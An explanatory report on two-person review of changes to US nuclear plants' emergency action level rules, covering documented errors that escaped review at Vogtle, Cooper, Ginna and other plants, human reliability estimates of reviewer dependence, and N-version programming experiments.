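# Two-person review of changes to safety-critical procedures and decision rules

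## What a two-person review is and what it checks

In a two-person review, or four-eyes review, someone other than the author of a change must check it before it takes effect. Organisations that run dangerous systems use it to control changes to their safety procedures. The initiator proposes the change and usually drafts it. The reviewer checks the draft, and a manager with authority over the procedure then approves the change.

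Many of these procedures contain decision rules, which specify in writing the action or classification that observed conditions require. For example, a rule might require operators to shut a valve once the pressure behind it passes a set value. Each test in a rule is called a decision point. It can be a threshold, a yes/no question, or an "and" or "or" between two conditions. Decision points are often only a word or symbol long, so they are easy to change by accident or miss when reading.

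The emergency procedures of US nuclear plants are a good example of the problem because they consist largely of decision rules, much depends on them, and the federal regulator publishes many of the documents.

### How a nuclear plant classifies an emergency

Federal regulations require every US nuclear plant to have a standard scheme for classifying emergencies. The scheme's basic unit is the emergency action level (EAL). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) defines an EAL as an observable threshold that the plant sets in advance and that puts the plant in an emergency class.

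The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, the industry's guidance for writing such schemes, defines the four classes and states the purpose of each in the draft of its seventh revision. An Unusual Event, the lowest class, means that the plant's safety may be declining or its security is under threat. No release that would need an offsite response is expected yet, and the declaration is meant to bring the operating staff to readiness. An Alert means an actual or potential substantial loss of safety. Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities get current information on the plant.

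At a Site Area Emergency, major functions that protect the public have failed or probably will. The operator staffs its emergency centres, sends out monitoring teams and ensures that the people needed for an evacuation near the site are at their posts. At a General Emergency, the reactor core is melting or seriously damaged, or soon will be, and containment is at risk. Releases could exceed federal exposure guidelines beyond the immediate area of the site. A hostile attack can also trigger any of the upper three classes.

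Cooper Nuclear Station in Brownville, Nebraska, sets out its emergency action level (EAL) scheme in Nebraska Public Power District's *Emergency Plan Implementing Procedure* (2021). More than 200 of the document's 274 pages are a bases document, which records the reasons for each threshold and condition. Only the Emergency Director may declare an emergency, and the director cannot delegate that duty. The director has 15 minutes to declare after operators first have indications that conditions have exceeded an EAL, or after the results arrive if the EAL depends on an analysis such as a dose assessment. The utility warns its staff not to treat the 15 minutes as a grace period in which to fix the problem and avoid declaring. After the declaration, the plant must be able to notify state and local agencies within another 15 minutes.

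Some of the most serious classifications depend on three physical barriers between the radioactive fission products and the outside world. The fuel cladding encloses the fuel pellets. The reactor coolant system is the pressure boundary formed by the reactor vessel and its piping, out to the isolation valves. The primary containment surrounds the reactor and its connections. For each barrier, the procedure gives observable thresholds for a "loss" and a "potential loss". A loss means that the barrier can no longer be relied on to contain radioactive material, and a potential loss means that a loss has become more likely. Staff assess the barriers one by one and then apply the rule below.

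| Class | Condition of the barriers | Combinations, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| General Emergency | Loss of any two barriers, and loss or potential loss of the third | 4 |
| Site Area Emergency | Loss or potential loss of any two barriers | 16 |
| Alert | Any loss or potential loss of either the fuel cladding or the reactor coolant system | 4 |
| No class under this rule | Containment alone affected, or all three barriers intact | 3 |

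The last column counts combinations of barrier states. Each of the three barriers can be intact, potentially lost or lost, which makes 27 combinations, and each combination belongs to the highest class whose condition it meets. Damage to the containment alone does not produce an Alert, because the containment thresholds are used only to raise an Alert to one of the two higher classes.

If the words "or potential loss" are deleted from the top line, three of the four combinations that required a General Emergency drop to a Site Area Emergency. In each of those three, two barriers are lost and the third is potentially lost.

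### One change, from draft to issue

Suppose a member of the emergency-preparedness staff at a plant like Cooper accidentally deletes the three words while retyping the rule to fit a new page layout.

The person who wrote the change, called the initiator, describes it, gives a reason and signs to confirm authorship and intent. In this case, the initiator states, and believes, that the new page changes the layout but not the meaning. The new page still cannot directly replace the old one, because Cooper treats its classification procedure as part of the emergency plan, and staff must send any proposed change to it through a separate procedure for such changes. An early decision, called the screening, determines how much review the change will get.

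The draft then goes to the reviewer. In a 2003 letter to the regulator, Cooper Nuclear Station reported adding a section on two roles, the Independent Qualified Reviewer and the Independent Qualified Approver. Judging by the titles, a plant wants the people in these roles to be independent of the author and to know the subject well enough to see a mistake.

Under *Technical Reviews*, an engineering procedure for a nuclear site, the reviewing engineer's signature, with the proper documentation, means that the engineer has completed the defined requirements. It does not guarantee that the text is right. For operations procedures and work orders, the engineer takes the review criteria from whichever procedure governs the writing of that kind of document. A reviewer who has to compare the new text word by word with the old rule has a good chance of finding missing words, but one who only has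 to check that the page follows the site's format can miss them and still sign truthfully.

The approver then signs the change, which puts the organisation's authority behind it. The approver does not have to repeat the technical work. At Callaway Energy Center, a nuclear plant in Missouri, a supervisor can allow a worker to skip a step in a written instruction. The supervisor must either know the instruction technically or get the agreement of somebody who does, and must check that the worker has recorded a proper reason. Approving a whole procedure is a larger decision, but a manager may rely on other people's knowledge in the same way. If the approver relies on a reviewer who read only for format, nobody after the initiator has considered what the rule means.

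The last step is to issue the revised document. The front page of *Developing and Maintaining Performance Documents* (2024), a procedure at the Department of Energy's Paducah site in Kentucky, shows what an organisation typically records at this point. It gives the names of a subject matter expert and the approver, a nuclear safety review number, the approval and effective dates (both 27 August 2024), the date of the next required review and a log of earlier changes.

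Cooper's front page has similar entries, including the post responsible for the procedure and the authority that approved it. The version with the three-barrier rule above took effect on 27 October 2021. It corrected a comparison symbol that an earlier reformatting had changed by mistake. The plant's regulatory affairs manager reported the change to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in a letter dated 3 November. Only the plant's own staff, therefore, check a change of this sort before it takes effect.

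In the imagined case, the rule would be wrong even though every signature could be honest. The initiator meant only to change the layout, the reviewer completed the required steps, and the approver had the authority to approve.

### Kinds of check

People at a nuclear plant use the word "check" for several different activities. Callaway Energy Center sets out the formal definitions in a staff handbook, and most of them concern physical work on equipment, such as an operator closing a valve.

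An operator self-checks alone by stopping, thinking, acting and reviewing. The operator touches the label on the valve, reads the identifier aloud, compares it with the written instruction, thinks about the effect of the action, and afterwards confirms that the valve did what it should. Callaway expects the same of people doing desk work, including when they revise procedures or review and approve documents, whether or not somebody else will verify the work afterwards.

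In peer checking, the operator tells a knowledgeable colleague what they intend to do before doing it. The colleague either confirms that the valve and the movement are correct or stops the operator. The operator still has to self-check. Callaway relies on both checks, and peer checking loses much of its value if either person depends on the other.

Concurrent verification also puts two people in the same place at the same time, but it is more formal. Callaway reserves it for steps where a mistake would immediately and irreversibly harm people or plant. The written instruction must specify it, and both people record that they did it. Each person separately confirms the component's condition before, during and after the action.

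Independent verification comes after the action. A second person, separated from the first by physical distance, time and thought, determines the component's condition. The verifier can look at the valve's position or read an instrument that shows whether water is flowing downstream. Callaway bars anyone who served as peer checker or concurrent verifier from independently verifying the same action, probably because someone who has already agreed that this is the right valve will tend to go on agreeing. The plant's shift management can waive the verification where it would expose the verifier to radiation or another hazard.

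Technical review and managerial approval apply to documents. A technical reviewer checks whether the content is correct against the organisation's criteria. *Technical Reviews* distinguishes five forms for engineering work, including a design check, a design verification and a formal design review. The approving manager decides whether the organisation should adopt the document, considering responsibility and timing as well as correctness.

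The review of a changed decision rule is a technical review, but it shares two features with checks on equipment. It happens before the change can do harm, as a peer check does, and the reviewer is supposed to think independently of the author, as in an independent verification. Independence is harder to achieve with a document because the reviewer starts with the author's finished text and often the author's explanation of what it means, whereas someone verifying a valve can look at the valve itself.

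### Why an error in a rule lies dormant

When an operator closes the wrong valve, often flow stops where it should continue, an alarm sounds, or the verifier finds the valve in the wrong position. Callaway's peer checks and concurrent verifications both end with two people confirming the expected result. A change to a decision rule has no such result to confirm. After the new page goes into use, the plant runs exactly as it did the day before, and the three missing words make no difference until two barriers fail and the third is in doubt. An error that passes every review and enters the procedure in force is called an escaped error, and it can go unnoticed until the conditions covered by the rule occur.

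A mistake that nobody catches in the source text also spreads to every copy. Cooper's staff classify events from a matrix, a large chart that must match the bases document word for word. The plant keeps copies in the control room, the simulator, the emergency operations facility, the technical support centre, the joint information centre and the emergency preparedness office. The simulator copy is perhaps the most troublesome, because crews rehearse there. A crew that practises from the altered matrix learns the altered rule, and an instructor who marks the crew against the same matrix will not notice the error.

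At Cooper, somebody should independently verify the director's decision before the declaration, unless this would take the plant past the 15-minute limit. That exception is sensible because a late declaration leaves the public less time to act. But even with enough time, the check would do little to catch an error in the matrix that the review of the change had missed, because the verifier reads the same matrix as the director. If the matrix is wrong, two careful people will apply it correctly and agree on the wrong class. Verification can catch a misreading of the matrix, but only the earlier review, which has no 15-minute limit, is well placed to catch a fault in the matrix itself.

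An error that escapes review need not lead to a wrong declaration, because other defences exist. Nebraska Public Power District tells its staff to identify every EAL that has been met and to declare the highest class among them. If the faulty barrier rule places a core-damage accident too low, the accident might still reach a General Emergency through the separate EALs for radiation releases. The Emergency Director may also classify on judgement, by comparing events directly with the definition of each class. Two lost barriers and a threatened third would fit the definition of a General Emergency fairly well. Relying on judgement would be hard, though, because the director would have to distrust the matrix within 15 minutes, during an accident, after years of training to follow it.

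Later reviews might find the mistake when there is no emergency. Federal rules require people with no direct responsibility for running the emergency-preparedness programme to review all of its elements at least once every 24 months. Because that review covers the whole programme, it would find a missing "or potential loss" only if somebody read that line closely enough. Individual procedures may wait longer. The Paducah procedure that took effect in August 2024 has its next required review in November 2028.

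Cooper's procedure also covers emergencies that staff miss at the time. If the condition has passed when they discover it, they don't declare an emergency, but they must report the event to the regulator within one hour of the discovery. This works if somebody misread the matrix or overlooked an instrument, but a crew that correctly followed a faulty rule would have no reason to check for a missed emergency.

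## Errors that passed review in emergency classification rules

At least eight US nuclear plants have had a faulty emergency action level (EAL) in force at some time since 2008. A crew that followed the written rule during an accident could have declared the wrong class of emergency, or the right class too late. None of the published accounts describes a real emergency in which this happened.

Vogtle, a plant in Georgia, has the fullest public record, which consists of three Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) documents titled *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant*. They are a 2014 inspection report on a calculation error, an April 2017 letter about a copying error, and an October 2017 report of a follow-up inspection. The record for Ginna, in New York State, is one paragraph in the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, a running list of violations. The record for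 Cooper is the letter in which Nebraska Public Power District reported its correction.

Lochbaum (2016) lists the other five cases in *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record. He gives each plant only a few sentences and leaves out most of the circumstances.

| Plant | Error in the rule | Likely effect on classification | Time in force | Found by |
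|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle | Thresholds in two radiation EALs 60 times too high | Two highest classes declared late | March 2008 to May 2013 | Operating company |
| Vogtle | Thresholds in the same two EALs transposed, 42 times off | Declaration late, or class too high | October 2014 to October 2016 | NRC |
| Vogtle | Key words missing from a Site Area Emergency EAL | Declaration late | 1 to 25 July 2017 | Operating company |
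| Ginna | Wrong threshold for a potential loss of containment | General Emergency late, or Site Area Emergency missed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cooper | "Greater than" became "greater than or equal to" | Unusual Event declared at exactly the threshold | Revision 69 until October 2021 | Not stated |
| Columbia | Miscalculated thresholds for radiation releases | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
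| Calvert Cliffs | Miscalculated threshold, too low | General Emergency declared without need | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kewaunee | Two thresholds above the range of the monitors | Class too low | Not stated | NRC |
| Prairie Island | Two thresholds above the range of the monitors | Alert missed | Not stated | NRC |
| Crystal River 3 | Threshold above the range of the monitor | General Emergency missed | Not stated | NRC |

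The errors fall into five kinds: copying, symbols, calculation, logic, and a mismatch between the rule and the plant. Reviewers find each kind by checking the rule against a different document, so a reviewer with the wrong document can compare every line and still miss the error.

### Numbers copied into the wrong place

In October 2014, somebody transposed numbers while copying them from a calculation into Vogtle's emergency classification procedure. Engineers had correctly calculated what two radiation monitors would read during a release large enough for a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency. One monitor is on the plant vent, and the other is on the steam jet air ejector, which draws gas out of the turbine's condenser. After the change, the thresholds in force differed from the correct ones by a factor of 42.

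In its April letter, the NRC said that crews might have declared an emergency late, or declared too high a class and needlessly advised the public to take protective action. If the two monitors' values had been swapped, both risks would follow, because one threshold would be 42 times too high and the other 42 times too low.

The operating company, Southern Nuclear, accepted the facts but argued that its crews had other ways to reach the right class in time. A note in the EALs gave dose assessment, an estimate of the radiation people would receive, as the preferred basis for a decision. The NRC disagreed. The same EALs also told the Emergency Director not to delay a declaration to wait for that assessment. In a fast-moving accident, the extra staff would not have reached their posts within 15 minutes, and Vogtle's assessment software had no rapid version. The agency rated the violation White,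 the second-lowest of its four colour grades, meaning low to moderate safety significance.

The October report has the most detail about the people who checked the rule. According to the NRC, Southern Nuclear's investigators counted eight occasions when somebody noticed the transposition or could have. The Plant Review Board and the Management Review Committee, through which the station's managers oversee such documents, missed several of these chances, and the investigators concluded that the two bodies had not adequately reviewed what they were approving. The operations and nuclear oversight departments also missed the error in their reviews.

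An outside vendor found the transposition, but the emergency-preparedness staff, both at the plant and at company level, either did not recognise what the vendor had told them or did not act on it. Staff also failed twice, in November 2015 and July 2016, to log the transposition properly in the plant's system for tracking and fixing problems. By November 2015 the faulty thresholds had been in force for 13 months, and they stayed in force for another 11. NRC staff finally noticed them while reviewing an application to amend the plant's licence.

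The NRC does not describe what the reviewer of the October 2014 draft did. Most of the causes the investigators gave concern working conditions. Staff changes had left too few people qualified to prepare and review changes to the emergency plan, and managers had let a "production mindset" develop. Long-standing staffing gaps and repeated drill failures were also a distraction.

We can learn more about the review from two of the repairs. Southern Nuclear reinstated an instruction to use checklists, so someone must have removed it earlier. The company also told staff to discuss data formats with outside groups when requesting numbers for a procedure. The monitor values had probably arrived in a different layout from the table the writers had to fill.

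To catch the transposition, a reviewer needed to compare the new table with the calculation results, one monitor at a time. Reading the procedure alone would not have been enough, because a threshold that is 42 times too high looks like any other number, particularly to somebody who does not work with that monitor every day.

### A changed symbol

The error at Cooper was a single wrong symbol in emergency action level (EAL) AU1.2, which is for an Unusual Event in the group covering releases of radioactive effluent. A "greater than" sign became "greater than or equal to" when staff put the classification procedure into the station's standard format during Revision 69.

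The two versions of the rule differ only if a measurement is exactly at the limit. In that case, the plant would declare its lowest class of emergency even though the approved rule did not call for it. Nebraska Public Power District told the regulator that the correction was editorial and did not affect classification. This seems right, at least about the practical effect.

Confusing > with ≥ can be more serious in a rule that counts things than in one that uses a continuous scale. For a radiation reading, the two symbols give different results only when the reading is exactly at the threshold. In a rule about barriers, the same mistake changes "more than one barrier lost" to "one or more barriers lost", which describes a very different accident. A reviewer therefore has to know what the symbol is comparing before deciding that the error is minor.

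The utility corrected the symbol in Revision 71, so the error had also survived Revision 70. It did not tell the NRC the date Revision 69 took effect, who noticed the mistake, or what the reviewer had done. Someone reading for sense would probably miss such a change because the sentence reads equally well with either symbol. Finding it takes a character-by-character comparison with the last approved text. Reformatting makes that comparison harder because it changes nearly every line, which hides the one difference in meaning among differences in layout.

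### Faulty calculations

Before the transposition, a calculation error had made the thresholds for the same two Vogtle EALs 60 times too high from March 2008 to May 2013. A release could have been 50 times the size that called for a General Emergency without reaching the threshold. Crews would have needed other evidence to recognise the emergency, and the NRC concluded that this could have delayed the declaration.

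Comparing the procedure with the calculation would have exposed the transposition but not this error, because correctly copied values would have matched the faulty calculation. To find the error, the reviewer needed to redo the calculation, ideally without starting from the first engineer's working, or at least to estimate independently how large the answer should be.

Federal rules required at least two reviews of the whole emergency-preparedness programme during those five years, but the thresholds remained wrong throughout. Southern Nuclear found the error only after experience at its other plants prompted staff to check Vogtle for the same problem. The NRC again rated the violation White, but it gave the company credit for finding and fixing an error that the agency thought routine work was unlikely to reveal. Because so much time had passed since the mistake, NRC inspectors did not attribute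 it to any current weakness at the plant.

Columbia, in Washington State, also had calculation errors in its thresholds for a Site Area Emergency and a General Emergency. The NRC sanctioned the owner in October 2012. Lochbaum does not say whether the errors made the thresholds too high or too low, by how much, how long they lasted or what the reviewer did.

At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the owner was replacing the radiation monitors on the main steam lines of Unit 2, and a miscalculation for the new monitors set the General Emergency threshold too low. Workers could then have declared the highest class of emergency when conditions did not require it. The NRC sanctioned the owner in October 2014. Lochbaum does not describe the review in this case either. New monitors can need new thresholds, so a changed threshold would not by itself have alarmed a reviewer.

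### Missing words and broken logic

For most of July 2017, the emergency classification rules at the Vogtle nuclear plant were missing key words from SS2.1, a Site Area Emergency action level (EAL) for malfunctions of plant systems. An EAL is the observable test for an initiating condition, which describes an event in general terms. The NRC found that the omission had made the EAL ineffective, but gave the violation its lowest rating, Green, because the initiating condition was still correct. A crew that read both would probably have declared the right emergency class, but more slowly.

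The operating company's analysis of the root causes of the transposition is dated 5 July, and on 22 July the company told the NRC that it was ready for the follow-up inspection. SS2.1 was missing words on both dates. Company staff found the omission, and the plant issued a standing order with the corrected text. The NRC does not quote the missing words or describe how the initiator and reviewer handled the change.

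Missing words are difficult to see when the remaining text still makes sense. To catch them, a reviewer would need to compare the draft with the approved wording. After the transposition, Southern Nuclear had a third party compare the EALs in force with the version that the NRC had approved. The third party found discrepancies, and this may be how the error in SS2.1 was discovered.

A reviewer without the approved wording could still use the bases document to check whether the test does what the initiating condition above it requires. The NRC's July 2026 inspection guidance treats that document as an integral part of the emergency action level (EAL) scheme, to be controlled as part of it.

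Exelon, the owner of Ginna, issued a revision with the wrong threshold for a potential loss of containment in the table covering the three fission product barriers. The NRC called the change inadvertent and cited the company in September 2016, with a White rating. The agency's summary does not give the correct or incorrect threshold, so it is unclear whether somebody miscopied a number, changed a word or altered a condition. It also does not give the length of time the error was in force, identify who first noticed it, or describe the review.

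The consequences are clearer, because this one entry feeds into the three-barrier rule. Suppose that the faulty threshold stopped a crew from recording a potential loss of containment. Nine of the 27 combinations of barrier states include a potential loss of containment, and in five of those nine the plant would end up one class too low:

- If the fuel cladding and the reactor coolant system are both lost, the correct class is a General Emergency, but the crew would arrive at a Site Area Emergency.
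- If only one of those two barriers is lost or potentially lost, the correct class is a Site Area Emergency, but the crew would arrive at an Alert. Four combinations fit this description.

This matches the NRC's warning that Exelon's mistake could have delayed the declaration of a General Emergency or prevented the declaration of a Site Area Emergency. A reviewer looking only at the containment column would see one wrong entry, and would have to follow it through to the final classification to see how much it mattered.

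None of the ten errors is known to be a flowchart question with its answers reversed, or an "and" that became an "or". The SS2.1 and Ginna errors are the closest, and the NRC's description of the Ginna error is too brief to rule out either kind of mistake. The lack of a clear example is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare.

Some faulty rules come from deliberate decisions rather than slips. In April 2008 the NRC cited Ginna for changing its EALs between 1996 and 2001 without first getting the agency's approval. The changes had made the emergency plan less effective. Lochbaum lists a similar violation at the Summer plant in South Carolina in 2007, where workers had improperly revised the EALs. The NRC said the violation would normally bring a $130,000 fine, but it did not impose one. In cases like these, the initiator and reviewer may both have read the new text correctly and agreed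 with it. Comparing it with an older version would only confirm that the wording had been changed as intended.

### Rules that do not fit the plant

A correctly calculated and copied threshold is still useless if the plant's instruments can't show when it has been reached. At Kewaunee, in Wisconsin, two emergency action levels specified radiation levels higher than the monitors could display. Lochbaum compares this to checking a 55 mph speed limit with a speedometer that stops at 40. The NRC sanctioned Kewaunee's owner in October 2008.

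In April 2010, NRC inspectors found two more thresholds beyond the range of the monitors at Prairie Island, in Minnesota. These thresholds would have prevented the plant from declaring an Alert when conditions warranted it. In June 2011, the inspectors found the same fault at Crystal River 3, in Florida, where the monitor for one airborne release path could not read as high as the General Emergency threshold.

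An error of this kind can only make a crew less likely to declare an emergency. The threshold is above the top of the display's scale, so the crew never sees the reading that the rule requires. Workers might still recognise the emergency from other evidence, but the EAL cannot trigger a declaration. Lochbaum does not report how long any of the three plants had the faulty thresholds or what their reviewers did.

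Comparing the procedure with its previous version or with the calculation might not have exposed the error, because all three could contain the same unreachable number. The reviewer needed to check the instrument's range in its specification or on the control room display. An emergency planning expert might not think to ask for the range, which people who work on instruments would know where to find.

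Lochbaum's main complaint is that owners did not learn from one another. He argues that after the NRC sanctioned Kewaunee, the other plants should have checked their own thresholds for the same fault. The complaint seems fair, even though the errors at Prairie Island and Crystal River may predate the finding at Kewaunee. Owners can do this kind of checking, since Southern Nuclear found the miscalculated thresholds at Vogtle because of a problem elsewhere in its fleet.

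A mismatch can also start with the plant's equipment, while the text of the rule stays the same. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant*, a letter on a 2020 inspection report, concerns improperly calibrated radiation monitors inside the containment. They read too high and would have led crews to declare too serious an emergency. In 2023, NRC inspectors reported that a modification to Vogtle's main steam isolation valves had accidentally disabled both trains of the containment hydrogen monitors, which the plant needs to judge the state of the containment barrier.

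The River Bend nuclear plant in Louisiana had a simpler version of the problem. According to Lochbaum, its earthquake monitors were out of service for long periods in 2004 and 2005. Workers knew this but neither provided substitute instruments nor revised the emergency action levels (EALs) that depended on the readings.

Two-person review of rule changes could not have caught these faults, because nobody had proposed changing a rule. To catch them, the reviewers of the equipment work would have had to ask which EALs relied on that equipment.

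### The missing denominator

All ten errors passed review and were discovered later. Calculating how often reviewers miss an error would also require the number they caught. Reviewers would have missed half the errors if they had caught ten others over the same period, but only 1% if they had caught 990.

Neither the NRC nor Lochbaum says how many errors were caught or how many changes were reviewed. These numbers are hard to get from public documents, as Cooper's letter shows. In it, the utility reported the change it had put into effect and summarised its analysis. When a reviewer finds a mistake in a draft, the initiator can correct it before there is anything to report, so public documents may not show that the review caught an error.

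The number of errors that passed review is uncertain too. Vogtle's miscalculated thresholds were in the rules for five years before anyone found them, and other plants may have errors that nobody has found. Lochbaum describes his list as abridged, and he chose its entries to show that emergency plans were unreliable.

The cases are also a poor guide to which kinds of error are most common. Seven of the ten involve numerical thresholds for radiation. These may be especially easy to get wrong, since engineers have to calculate them and then match them to particular monitors. But an inspector can also check them easily, by comparing the number with the instrument's range. There is no such simple test for a misplaced "or" in a long sentence, so errors of logic could be more common than the published cases suggest.

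For most of the plants, it is unclear whether the reviewer compared the new rule with the right document and missed the error, or never made the comparison. At Vogtle, investigators found that the two management bodies had not adequately reviewed the material they were given, so even the best-documented case is poor evidence of how often a careful reviewer misses a mistake.

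## How likely two people are to miss the same error

Safety engineers estimate a reviewer's miss rate, the share of errors the reviewer fails to notice, because it can't be found in public documents. They also have to estimate dependence, which is how much one person's missing an error raises the chance that the other will miss it too. Dependence often affects how many errors go undetected more than the miss rate does.

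### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose an initiator gets one decision point in 100 wrong without noticing, and the reviewer misses one error in ten. If the two people's misses are independent, the chance that a decision point is wrong and stays wrong after review is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. A second reviewer who also misses one error in ten, independently of the others, would reduce it to one in 10,000.

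Multiplying the two people's miss rates gives the correct chance that both miss an error only if the reviewer misses the errors the initiator left in the draft no more often than other errors. This condition is hard to meet because the initiator has already read the draft and corrected the mistakes that were easy to see. The remaining mistakes got past one competent person and may well be harder than average for the next to find. A miss rate measured by planting random mistakes in a document would therefore probably be too low for real drafts.

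The standard treatment of this problem in the nuclear industry is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), written at Sandia Laboratories for the NRC so that engineers could include human error in their calculations of plant risk. The 1980 text is an interim draft, and a revised edition followed in 1983. If two equally accurate people worked independently, the chance that one made an error and the other missed it would be the square of their error rate, but Swain and Guttmann call such independence "most unusual".

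### Estimates for people who check

The handbook's estimates for checking vary widely with how the checker works. Swain and Guttmann give a 1% chance of missing a wrong setting on a walk-around inspection of equipment if the inspector ticks off each item while looking at it. If the inspector looks at several items and then ticks them all off, the chance rises to 10%, with a plausible range of 5% to 50%.

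Supervisors do much worse in one of the handbook's examples. A supervisor has told an operator to reopen a valve, and the operator has forgotten. Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor wrongly believes the valve is open, because operators carry out such instructions so reliably that supervisors seldom check. They advise analysts to give the supervisor no credit for catching the error in a case like this.

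A 10% miss rate is therefore a reasonable figure for a worked example, but it comes from inspecting equipment. The rate for reading a revised rule could be higher or lower.

### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann treat dependence as a continuous scale and pick five points on it. In the formulas below, N is the reviewer's miss rate when the initiator's work doesn't influence it. Each formula gives the reviewer's miss rate after the initiator has made an error. The last column applies each formula to 100 drafting errors, with N set to 0.1.

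| Dependence | Reviewer's miss rate | Errors that escape, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 |

Each of the three middle formulas starts with a reviewer's miss rate of N and raises it part of the way towards 1, the rate at which the reviewer misses every error. The rate rises by a twentieth of the distance at low dependence, a seventh at moderate and half at high. If N is 0.1, the distance is 0.9, so high dependence adds 0.45 and gives a miss rate of 0.55.

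These formulas imply that a more careful reviewer helps little when dependence is high. Suppose a plant replaces its reviewer with one who is 100 times more accurate, so that N falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of escaped errors falls from 10 to 0.1 at zero dependence, but only from 55 to 50 at high dependence. Keeping the original reviewer and reducing dependence from high to moderate would help more, lowering the number from 55 to 23.

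Analysts often skip the formulas and use fixed miss rates of 5%, 15% and 50% for the three middle levels. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) allows this only when N is 0.01 or less. When N is 0.1, the shortcut gives the absurd result that a reviewer with low dependence would miss fewer errors (5 in 100) than a fully independent one (10 in 100).

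### Choosing the level

An analyst must choose the level of dependence that fits a pair of people. According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence is higher when the two tasks are closer together in time and place, and when the two people are more alike in training, status and responsibility. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher one, because it gives a more cautious estimate of the probability of failure.

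Their most useful illustration for document review is a man checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures again in the same direction, dependence between the two checks is high. Adding it from bottom to top makes dependence low, though he could still misread a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts over, he will have forgotten the arithmetic, and the second attempt is essentially independent. But the delay does not help much with an ambiguous instruction on the form, because he will probably interpret it the same way again, so dependence remains high or complete.

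Two colleagues can be nearly independent in missing one kind of error and almost completely dependent in missing another. Two engineers who separately recalculate a radiation threshold may well catch each other's arithmetic slips. But if both learned the same wrong method for estimating a release, they will get the same wrong threshold. Dependence also rises if the reviewer knows the initiator's answer before starting.

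Bell and Swain apply the model to two control room operators during a small leak of reactor coolant. One works at the control panels while the other spends most of the time on the telephone, directing a junior colleague who is moving valves elsewhere in the plant. They estimate a 2% chance that the first operator forgets to start cooling the reactor down. They judge that the operator on the telephone would catch about half of the first operator's errors, which is high dependence. The chance that both miss the step is then 1.02%. Multiplying 2% by 2%, as if the operators were independent, would have given 0.04%, about 25 times lower.

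### How much of the model is judgement

Swain and Guttmann based some of their figures on counted errors. For arithmetic, they used a study in which 12 experienced inspectors measured the positions of holes in a steel plate and then did simple sums with the readings. The inspectors made nine mistakes in 698 opportunities, so the handbook uses an error rate of about 1%.

They had no such counts for the five levels of dependence. They first tried dividing the scale into equal quarters, with miss rates of about 25%, 50% and 75%, but the jump between zero and low dependence seemed much too large. They also tried a logarithmic scale, but for two tasks with error rates of 0.3% each, it put the chance of failing both at about 0.004% even with some dependence, which they considered unrealistically low. They settled on the present values because the results looked believable to people who knew the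 work, and they called the values interim.

They wrote that much of the handbook represented their own judgement, and they hoped that others would "verify our speculations". The uncertainty ranges are also judgements, as Bell and Swain point out, and are not statistical confidence limits.

There is even less evidence on changes to procedures. For written procedures that reach the working crew, the handbook gives each item a 0.3% chance of being wrong and each intended item the same chance of being missing. A procedure with 300 items would have about one wrong item and one missing. But Swain and Guttmann said they could not estimate the chance of an error in changing an existing procedure, which is the initiator's task.

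More than 40 years later, *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) still describes dependence between human actions as a critical source of uncertainty. Under the NRC's newer guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, analysts identify how the first failure changes the situation in which the second person acts. This should make their reasoning easier to inspect, but it does not provide the missing counts of how often reviewers overlook errors in procedures.

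The handbook's numbers are therefore reasonable for ranking arrangements and for estimating roughly how much they might differ. The handbook claims only that its figures are adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. The figures are not a sound basis for telling a plant manager that 23 errors in 100 will escape detection.

### Why people who never confer make the same mistakes

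The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, separate programmers each write a program from the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and the system takes the majority answer. With three programs, the system should still be right when one of them is wrong.

The method is based on hardware redundancy, where adding a spare component works well because parts that physically wear out tend to fail at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that there is no immediate reason to expect the same of design faults in software. The method works only to the extent that those faults show up independently.

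Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program from a single specification. Each version then went through a million automated tests. If two versions each failed one test in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail about one test in a million.

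The versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent. In a later study, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) reported that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the original conclusion that the statistical model based on independence had to be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

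Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described their work inaccurately. The two researchers had limited their conclusion to the problem their programmers solved, and a different problem might have produced fewer shared failures, or more. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that separate work does not guarantee independent errors, so anyone who relies on independence in another setting needs evidence for it there.

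Evidence that failures are independent is hard to get when failures are very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. They also argue that the subjective arguments for this assumption are too weak to replace an experiment. Two-person review has a milder form of this problem. If a pair of reviewers lets through one error in 1,000, a plant would need to track thousands of known errors to measure that rate, and it may see only a few errors a year.

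Interest in N-version programming has recently revived. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes this to AI models, which have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, although versions written by the same or similar models may share mistakes.

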